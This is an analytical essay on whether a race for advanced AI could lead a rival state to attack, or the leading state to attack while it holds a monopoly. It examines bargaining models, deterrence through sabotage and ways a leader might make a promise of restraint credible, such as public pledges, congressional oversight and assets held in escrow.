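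Fearon applies his argument to superintelligence as well as to present systems, by asking what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, predict random choices, or forecast the details of events that depend on too many interactions to observe. It would also need people and organisations to turn its ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. Without some such limits, he says, one can imagine endless threats that no policy would protect against.

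He makes an important exception for mind control. He has no good answer if AI could reliably manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who control nuclear weapons. But he considers it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade huge majorities of people to support whatever its owner wanted, and expects more division and distrust instead. Mueller says advocates expect AGI's powers to include tools for political manipulation, so those who expect more from AI would dispute his assumption about mass persuasion first.

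They could also reply that Fearon overestimates how much time the defender would have. Submarines and hypersonic missiles take years to build. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, a rival might see the danger and still respond too late. Fearon concedes that such delays could matter in conventional war. In the nuclear case, he relies partly on the attacker facing delays too, since it would have to build a vast network of sensors and weapons. Factories run by robots would reduce the attacker's delay and weaken his argument that human organisations will hold AI back.

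In the first table, the inefficiency condition holds once the leader can reduce the damage from 60 to 20 per cent of the prize, so an attacker in the model does not need a perfect strike. This could be another reason to think Fearon's standard is too demanding, but the model assumes that states weigh losses by their average, and few governments would accept the likely destruction of several cities. Patell and Guest likewise say that a decisive strategic advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation below "unacceptably disastrous levels".

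Recent AI tests give some support to Fearon's view that a one-off operation would be especially hard to plan. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid progress on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A disarming strike is an extreme example of a task that nobody can check in advance. However, these results are for the models of late 2026, and it would be risky to rely on this weakness lasting.

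### When does an early lead last?

A rival has less to fear from a lead that soon disappears than from one that keeps growing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates economic competition to study what determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. In some simulations, the two sides converge because technology spreads to the follower and the leader cannot expand its factories and infrastructure quickly enough to pull away. In others, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance.

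A lead in AI grows only if feedback widens it faster than imitation narrows it. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, and each year feedback adds 30 per cent to the gap while imitation removes 20 per cent. The gap then grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches about 26 points after ten years. If imitation removes 40 per cent instead, the gap shrinks to about 3.5 points over the same period.

RAND finds that dominance can develop through feedback other than AI improving itself, so it could emerge even if Davidson's loop turned out to be weak. A company with more users can collect more data and use it to improve its product. Its profits can also pay for data centres and power stations that a follower cannot afford to match.

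Some recent evidence suggests that leads in AI are hard to keep. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI took the lead after its progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic caught up after its own progress did the same in late 2025. But these companies work in the same country, recruit from the same pool of researchers and can buy similar chips, while governments may deny a foreign rival access to those researchers and chips. Theft could partly make up for the lost access. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the system itself.

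RAND also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. A government can act without violence by investing, copying or pooling resources with allies. But the finding resembles the logic of preventive war.

Economic dominance would not by itself let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival, as North Korea shows. But the rival could still lose markets, allies and influence, and a government that expected to lose almost everything except its independence might fight to prevent that. Whether it did would depend on how destructive a war would be.

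A temporary lead can be dangerous too. Patell and Guest suggest that if rivals expect an American advantage to fade, promises of restraint need to hold only until it does. But a shorter promise is not necessarily easier to believe. In Powell's model, war permanently settles how the prize is divided, so a leader that had only a year in which it could disarm its rival would have a strong reason to do so.

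### When would the inefficiency condition hold?

The rival's decision depends on the share it expects to keep after the shift. The table shows the share below which war would be certain.

| Damage from a war today | If the leader's chance of winning today is 0.3 | If the leader's chance of winning today is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.54 a year | Below 0.20 a year |
| 60% | Below 0.24 a year | Below 0.07 a year |
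| 90% | Below 0.02 a year | War is never certain |

The condition is easiest to meet if the rival is still strong and could stop the leader's rise without great destruction. If stopping it would mean a full nuclear war, the condition would be met only if the rival expected to lose nearly everything by waiting. A leader that is already much stronger than its rival is less likely to provoke a war.

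Between nuclear powers, the leader would therefore have to remove most of its rival's ability to retaliate, or gain control of the rival's politics, before the rival could respond. Having the best AI or the largest economy would not be enough. The speed that matters here is how fast states can build and deploy weapons. An AI might design a system of sensors and interceptors in a week, but if the leader needed three years to deploy it and the rival needed two years to hide more warheads or find other ways to deliver them, the rival could keep its deterrent.

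## Would a rival attack because it could not trust an AI leader's promise?

A rival that needed time to protect its nuclear deterrent might not yet know how much the leader's AI could do when it had to decide whether to attack. Even if it believed the leader's promise of restraint was sincere, it could prefer to stop the AI programme while it still could.

### Why a race gives rivals a reason to attack

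Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond to people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. Those people assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, China and Russia must regard an American project as a threat to their existence and have good reason to stop it. Anyone who uses these assumptions to justify a race must therefore accept that it could lead to war, though Katzke and Futerman don't argue that the assumptions are true.

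Some statements by Americans would make a promise of restraint harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

An all-out attack on the United States would be suicidal, so they consider a limited one. A rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that Washington would limit its response to avoid a nuclear war. It would need to destroy only enough to remove the American lead, but it would have to act before the AI system was finished. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in such a game presumably accept that the technology will be decisive, but real governments may not.

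Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either.
- The leader might hide its project, but rivals could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- The rival might think that it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then be so close that the leader could spare no time for safety.

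Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical and they have no experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving at explosive speed. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, since Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a bargain.

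Competition over AI could lead to war over Taiwan even if neither country attacks the other's data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. In March 2026 Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already in conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

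The argument also requires China to expect an extreme loss of power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes this as near-total disempowerment, in which the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. It adds that whether this would happen depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, since the United States would not become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

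### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the effort, by means ranging from covert interference with model training to physical damage to data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

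If the threat of sabotage kept the leader from getting a monopoly, the leader's promises would hardly matter, because the rival would not have to trust it to use a monopoly with restraint. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state does not arm if its rival can see it arming and is ready to attack. But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing, can stop it without unacceptable losses, and knows what will provoke an attack.

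Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that any of these conditions would hold. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he sets out several objections, some of them developed with two RAND colleagues. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks that neither could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and then use it to block the attack, which would give it a reason to hurry.

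He worries most that in a crisis, if each government had to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the other had gone too far, the policy would create suspicion close to paranoia and a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

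AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal suggests. In a reply to critics, also published on AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that building superintelligence would create severe tension whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They argue that threatened states would consider sabotage anyway, so it would be better to have agreed measures that make the threats more stable. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that a government would believe a threat to hit hundreds of targets in a nuclear-armed country.

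Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce new goods and weapons. No country would then gain complete dominance at a single moment, and he thinks leaders will see this clearly enough to resist attacking. Recent estimates of faster AI progress weaken his forecast somewhat, though they provide little evidence about how long factories and armies would need to use the results.

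Even if he is right about the pace, Krainin's result implies that gradual change reassures a rival only if the rival expects to keep up or cannot tell where the process will end. Gradual change may also keep the peace while leaving the weaker side worse off, as in Fearon's model of territorial concessions.

### When the leader is the attacker

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most direct assessment of the danger. They work at RAND, and they identify four things that affect whether a state will attack, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in his newsletter:

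- the kind of shift in power it expects
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, which includes facing excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The danger of an attack is greatest when a rival's leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and the first country to keep its lead. A promise of restraint would mainly affect what they expect the leading country to demand once it is stronger. If they believed it would never use its advantage to make demands of them, they could tolerate a large shift in power, even if they had an easy and effective way to prevent it.

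Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which can include raids short of war.

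Their finding reverses the standard story, in which a declining state attacks a rival that is about to pull ahead. Once a country has a monopoly on powerful AI, its relative power has probably peaked, because others will try to copy what it has done. The leader is then the declining state in the model, and the country catching up is the rising one, which cannot credibly promise to keep accepting a small share after it has AI of its own.

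Suppose the monopoly gives the leader a 0.9 chance of winning a war, but its rival will catch up next year and each side will then have an even chance. A war at that point would destroy 60 per cent of the prize. The rival could expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 a year from fighting, so the most it can credibly leave the leader is 0.80 a year. With δ still at 0.95, the leader's best result from peace is

1 + 19 × 0.80 = 16.2.

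The state with the monopoly can expect 0.9 × (1 − d) × 20 from a war today, where d is the share the war would destroy. If the monopoly lets it disarm its rival and suffer only 5 per cent damage, it can expect 17.1 and it attacks. At 20 per cent damage the figure falls to 14.4, and peace is possible. War is certain only if the damage is below 10 per cent.

The example suggests a reason for Burdette and Demelash's result. A country that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to fight a nuclear power with ordinary weapons. A country that already has the monopoly can use whatever capabilities its AI provides, and it knows what that AI can do, while its rival would be acting on a forecast. LawAI, an institute that studies AI and law, also suggests in a commentary that the first country to have AGI may be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals get it too.

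The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which the United States allowed to end without attacking the Soviet Union. But a war then would have brought heavy losses, so American restraint is weak evidence of what a country would do if its monopoly let it fight with few losses.

The possibility that the leader will attack also makes its earlier promises less believable. A rival may worry less about what the leader will demand in twenty years than about what it will do in the last months before its monopoly ends. If the rival expects the leader to be tempted to attack then, it has one more reason to act before the monopoly begins. The probability that a rival attacks to prevent a monopoly, though low, therefore depends partly on how likely a monopolist is to attack.

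### Acting on a mistaken belief

States decide whether to attack based on what their leaders believe, which may be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if no such strike were possible. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive, but if Mueller is right, that would keep the peace only if the governments concerned believed it.

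The running example shows how much confidence an attacker would need. Suppose the rival thinks the leader's AI will do one of two things. It will either prevent almost all the damage from a later war, so that peace is worth at most 1.95 to the rival, or it will leave full retaliation possible, so that peace is worth up to 12.4. If a war today would destroy 60 per cent of the prize, the rival can expect 5.6 from fighting. It prefers to attack if it puts the probability of being disarmed above about 65 per cent. If it thinks it can keep the war limited and destroy only 20 per cent, it expects 11.2, and a probability of about 11 per cent is enough. (In the model even a limited war settles everything, so the real figure would be higher.)

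Believing that a limited attack will stay limited is therefore as dangerous as believing that AI will be decisive, even if both beliefs are false.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This suggests that advisers with the same facts may disagree sharply because they expect different things from the technology, though an exercise cannot show what a president would do.

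Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice for people who work on AI policy, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could prepare them for it but also make them more willing to attack. The scepticism that Rendall and colleagues describe may be keeping the peace for now, but it will fade if AI keeps improving.

Contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it encourages everyone to neglect safety. Kreps's argument applies to wars that start from poor information. If the problem is that a rival cannot credibly promise restraint, a clearer view of its progress could confirm a government's fears and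 lead it to attack sooner.

### A race can be reckless without a war

Many discussions of the AI race concern a different problem, in which both countries develop AI carelessly and neither attacks the other. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this problem. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first.

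If a country expects its rival to be careful, it gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the better chance of coming first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | c = 15 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates while the other is careful | 65 | 50 |
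| It is careful while the other accelerates | 25 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 45 | 30 |

When c is 15, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 45 instead of 60. When c is 30, they face a coordination game. Each accelerates only if it expects the other to, so both can keep taking care as long as each is confident that the other will. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

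Katzke and Futerman think the real race resembles the coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. But the result depends on the numbers. In another of their examples, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds it.

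In RAND's model a country breaks its word immediately and the resulting accidents harm both sides, whereas in the commitment problem it breaks its word after it has become stronger and the weaker side bears the loss. The remedies therefore differ. Inspectors who could confirm that both countries were being careful would do much to solve RAND's coordination game, but they could not check how a country would use power it did not yet have.

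Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues for many rounds, in which care can pay because it brings better returns in the meantime. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If both countries choose a fixed pace, mutual care holds when the extra return from care in each round is greater than

h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

With c at 15, the expression in brackets is 5. Care then has to bring an extra return of about 0.6 a round if h is 0.1, and 5 a round if h is 0.5. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, when a declining rival also has the least time left to attack.

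The two problems affect each other because c includes the risk of conflict between great powers. If racing is likely to provoke an attack, c rises and restraint becomes more attractive. A country that dismisses this danger will see a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried country will see a reason to cooperate.

### What a rival could do instead of going to war

A rival that distrusts the leader's promise has several alternatives to war, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash put the probability of war so low. One is to try to catch up. If the gap stays small, the leader gains little power it could abuse, but both countries may then take the risks described in RAND's model.

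Theft is an easier way to keep up, and the Soviet Union stole key information from the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman point out a dilemma for the leader. If spies can steal its work, it will not stay ahead, but if its security is perfect, rivals may decide that only force will stop it. Strict security could also require concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in one attack.

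Covert sabotage can delay an AI programme at less risk than an air strike. Mueller notes that a victim may be unable to identify who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a warning, because the victim may take it for an accident or blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop an AI programme.

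A rival could address its worst fear more directly by building a larger or better-hidden nuclear force. In the earlier example, war was certain only if the leader could bring the damage from a later war below about 24 per cent of the prize. A rival that could keep the damage above that level would have less need to attack and would not have to stop the leader's AI programme. However, a state that feared a sudden disarming strike might also automate its decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

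The rival can also accommodate the leader and accept a smaller share, which looks better than war when war would destroy almost everything. If a war today would destroy 90 per cent of the prize, the rival could expect only 1.4 from fighting, less than the 1.95 it might get from a leader able to disarm it. A country that accommodates the leader may also still benefit from using AI in its economy. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that experts there do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

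### Making an attack less worthwhile

The leader can make an attack less attractive even if nobody believes its promises. Mueller groups the leader's options into protecting its AI programme, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rivals. Protection has an advantage over the other two because it does not require the leader to identify an attacker or be trusted.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States protect itself by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The policy is meant to help the country avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

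Dispersing an AI project across many data centres would make it more resilient. An attacker that can destroy ten data centres can stop a project that uses five, but can destroy only a fifth of a project spread evenly over fifty. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres if AGI turns out to need very large amounts of computing power. Mazarr also wants the United States to hide and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and to prepare society to keep working through an attack.

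If only the leader invests in resilience, its rival can lose the ability to damage the leader's AI programme, which was one way to prevent a monopoly, but the leader's promises become no easier to believe. Hardening also takes time and is visible, so a rival that relied on sabotage might attack before the work was finished. An attack is less likely if the rival can also protect itself against AI-enabled weapons, because it then has less to fear from the monopoly. A leader that wanted to avoid an attack would therefore have some interest in its rival's defences as well as its own.

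## What could make an AI leader's promise of restraint believable?

Dispersed data centres and hidden warheads take years to build, and an AI leader may need to reassure its rival sooner. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if it could easily do so. The United States would suffer badly in a preventive war started by China or Russia, even if it won, so it might gain by giving up the option of trampling in return for a lower risk of war. It sometimes made a similar choice in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

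### Why a sincere pledge may not last

A pledge the leader makes today must still hold once the leader has powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A country's good behaviour while others can constrain it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't. A penalty that would hurt the leader today may also matter little later, because AI could make the leader much richer. This problem is closely related to the cap on credible promises, which falls as the expected lead grows.

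The type-shift problem is that the leader's aims may change. Signalling models usually give each state a fixed "type", a set of aims that other states cannot observe, but real governments change their aims when new people take office or when those in power change their minds. A rival may also expect power itself to make officials more aggressive. No official has ever held the kind of dominance that powerful AI might bring, so even a long record of moderation is little guide to how officials would behave with it.

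### Four kinds of costly signal

A government that means to break its word can promise restraint as easily as one that means to keep it, so a convincing signal has to cost something. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to pay for credibility, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that they differ both in when the government pays and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal:

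- Tying hands creates a cost that the government will pay later, but only if it breaks its word. A public pledge does this if voters or allies would punish a breach.
- With sunk costs, the government pays at once and never gets the money back. Mobilising troops is the usual example, though it also improves the odds of victory.
- Installment costs fall due later whatever the government does. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, it then has to maintain the base, which Quek's figures put at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe.
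- With reducible costs, the government pays at once but recovers some or all of the cost if it does what it said. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they reduce a country's losses if it carries out a threat to fight.

President Kennedy used a reducible cost in the Cuban missile crisis when he evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantánamo base. The evacuation hardly changed the military balance, but it made his threats more believable because the United States now had less to lose in a war.

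Fearon and Quek were mainly thinking of threats. For a promise of restraint, the leader would have to recover its costs by not using its advantage.

### Why an aggressive leader would pay too

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to an AI leader that is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival.

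Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it. Dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. If the rival waits and the leader keeps its word, each side gets 0.

A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to prevent the war, since that is all it would save. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because it would save the same 10 and gain another 50. The aggressive leader can therefore match any sunk or installment cost that a restrained leader is willing to pay, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

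Sunk costs can work better for making threats believable than for promises of restraint. A state that cares deeply about a disputed territory gains more from having its threat believed than a bluffing state does, so it will give up more to be believed. But when the signal is a promise of restraint, a dishonest state gains more from being believed than an honest one.

The table shows what an aggressive leader would get after sending a signal that costs 55.

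| Kind of signal | If it keeps its word | If it breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | −5 |
| Sunk costs | −55 | −5 |
| Installment costs | −55 | −5 |
| Reducible costs | 0 | −5 |

An aggressive leader that has tied its hands, or incurred a reducible cost (one it can recover), does better by keeping its promise. If it has incurred sunk or installment costs, it loses 55 whether or not it keeps its promise, so it does better by breaking it and taking the 50. Patell and Guest show that tying hands and reducible costs can keep the peace only if the penalty for a breach is at least as large as the value of dominance to an aggressive leader.

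Even then, both kinds of leader send the same signal, so the rival can't tell which one it faces. But it doesn't need to know, because both will leave it alone.

A leader's refusal to tie its hands would reveal its aims in one case. An aggressive leader may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, its rival will catch up and become dangerous. If it considers that worse than a war now, and the penalty is at least 60, it will prefer an immediate war to tying its hands. Only a restrained leader will then accept the penalty.

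Patell and Guest also calculate that the rival will wait only if the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive is at most 10 per cent. This limit is the rival's loss from war (10) divided by its loss from being trampled (100). If each presidential election carried a 5 per cent chance of producing an aggressive leader, the risk over three elections would be about 14 per cent, and the rival would attack.

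This calculation assumes that the penalty would not stop the new leader. In the example, a penalty of 55 would also restrain an aggressive successor. It would not restrain one who values dominance at 200, and nobody can know in advance how highly a successor might value it.

### Do costly signals convince people?

Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

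| Kind of signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs were the only kind that increased credibility even when low. The other low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones. High costs clearly increased credibility for every kind except installment costs, where the improvement over a free signal could have been due to chance.

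Politicians seem to respond to such signals too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected the members' judgments of a country's resolve.

These experiments concern threats, so they are only indirect evidence about promises of restraint. But Quek's results raise a problem for Patell and Guest, who hope that several weak measures might together be enough. If small costs generally add no credibility, a package of minor reforms may achieve little unless their total cost is large. A half-hearted gesture could even suggest that the government is unwilling to do more.

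Quek's respondents also found expensive sunk-cost signals convincing. An AI leader might therefore reassure some people with a signal that, in theory, reveals nothing. Relying on this would be risky with a rival whose survival is at stake and whose analysts can work out that an aggressive leader would have sent the same signal. There is also little experience to draw on. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviews the examples in the mainstream literature and finds almost no clear-cut cases of sunk-cost signaling.

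### Would anyone punish a broken pledge?

The simplest way for the United States to commit itself to restraint would be to pledge publicly that it will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The pledge would be more credible if leaders expected to face "audience costs", the punishment that voters or foreign governments inflict on a leader who breaks a public commitment.

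Research on audience costs has mostly looked at leaders who threaten to use force and then back down. *Backing Out Or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) also examined leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. Abraham Lincoln pledged in his first inaugural address not to invade the South, and Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1916 on having kept the country out of war. Both later went to war, and Lincoln still won re-election in 1864.

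In a survey experiment, Levy and colleagues found that the public penalises leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then join it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021, in which people still punished a leader who backed down from a threat but were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out.

Patell and Guest share the doubt about voters, who may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to benefit. A president can also usually find an excuse. Southern forces had fired on Fort Sumter before Lincoln sent troops, and German submarines had sunk American ships before Wilson asked for war. An AI leader could say that its rival had attacked first or was about to.

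Foreign governments might care more. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Takei, who concluded from a survey experiment on East Asia that audience costs can make assurances credible. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need anything from other states. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something, because it would give up the chance to lead a prosperous world and have to rule by force instead. They doubt that this loss alone would be enough. In the example, a leader who wants dominance would have to value it at 50 or more.

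The historical record is also discouraging. Quek notes that the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states generally avoid tying their hands because they want to stay free to keep out of the wrong war. A pledge of restraint carries the opposite risk, since it could keep a state out of a war it considers necessary. Governments that value their freedom of action will probably dislike both kinds of commitment.

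### Giving Congress more control

A president might also make restraint more credible by sharing the decision to use force with Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order limited attacks without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution they must report such an attack within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to continue. Administrations have interpreted these limits narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", and in 2025 the Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

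Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress, or perhaps obtain its approval, before using force against another state. Congress did not pass similar bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023. An AI attack could also fall outside such a law. The 2014 bill's definition of a significant armed conflict, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A disarming strike by AI systems might involve no human soldiers and be over within hours.

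The rules on covert action leave a larger gap. As the law stood in early 2026, the president normally had to inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation began, but there were three exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president could inform only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in Congress and on its intelligence committees.
- The president could give no advance notice and explain why later, "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed.
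- After 180 days, the president could continue to keep the wider committees uninformed by stating that the extraordinary circumstances persisted.

Patell and Guest point out that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. They propose a fixed deadline for late reports, an end to the 180-day exception, and notice to more committees when a covert operation might amount to a use of force. The defence secretary can also restrict information about some highly classified programmes to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding this for weapons developed with AI.

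Congressional control would help with the type-shift problem, because more people would have to turn aggressive before the government could. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the president wants to trample the rival, and a 20 per cent chance that Congress would agree. If the two are independent, the combined risk is only 4 per cent, less than the 10 per cent that the rival in the example can accept. But the same election or crisis might produce both an aggressive president and a compliant Congress. If Congress would support such a president 70 per cent of the time, the risk is 14 per cent, which is more than the rival can accept.

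Foreign governments also cannot easily check whether congressional oversight of secret operations works, because the oversight is itself secret. Public reforms are easier to observe, but Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its rules on secret programmes or autonomous weapons to cover advanced AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close. They might then trust American intentions more but also fear American capabilities more, and be no more reassured overall.

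Appointing officials with a record of respect for other countries' sovereignty would be easier than passing a law. But officials leave office, and a rival may not know much about their views or trust those views to stay the same.

### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. Hostages served a similar purpose in the Peloponnesian War. Reiter describes how the two sides sometimes exchanged them to support a peace agreement, since a side that broke the agreement could expect its hostages to die.

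The United States could deposit money, equipment or computing power abroad and forfeit it if it broke its promise of restraint toward a rival. The deposit is a reducible cost, meaning one the country can recover by keeping its promise, so it could restrain even an aggressive leader. It also doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with this approach.

The first question is when the United States should get its assets back. An aggressive leader could wait until its deposit is returned and attack the next day. Returning it in stages doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a deposit of 55 is enough to deter an attack, but once the third party has returned half, the remaining 27.5 is much less than the 50 that dominance is worth.

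Patell and Guest's most interesting solution is for the United States to put an asset in escrow that it could still use. It could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and operate them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But AI chips lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. The host would also gain considerable power over the American economy, which might tempt it to make demands.

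The size of the deposit is harder to settle. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.7 per cent of one that AI has made five times as large. The deposit could grow with the economy, or it could consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But a government prepared to destroy another country seems unlikely to hold back for fear of losing artefacts.

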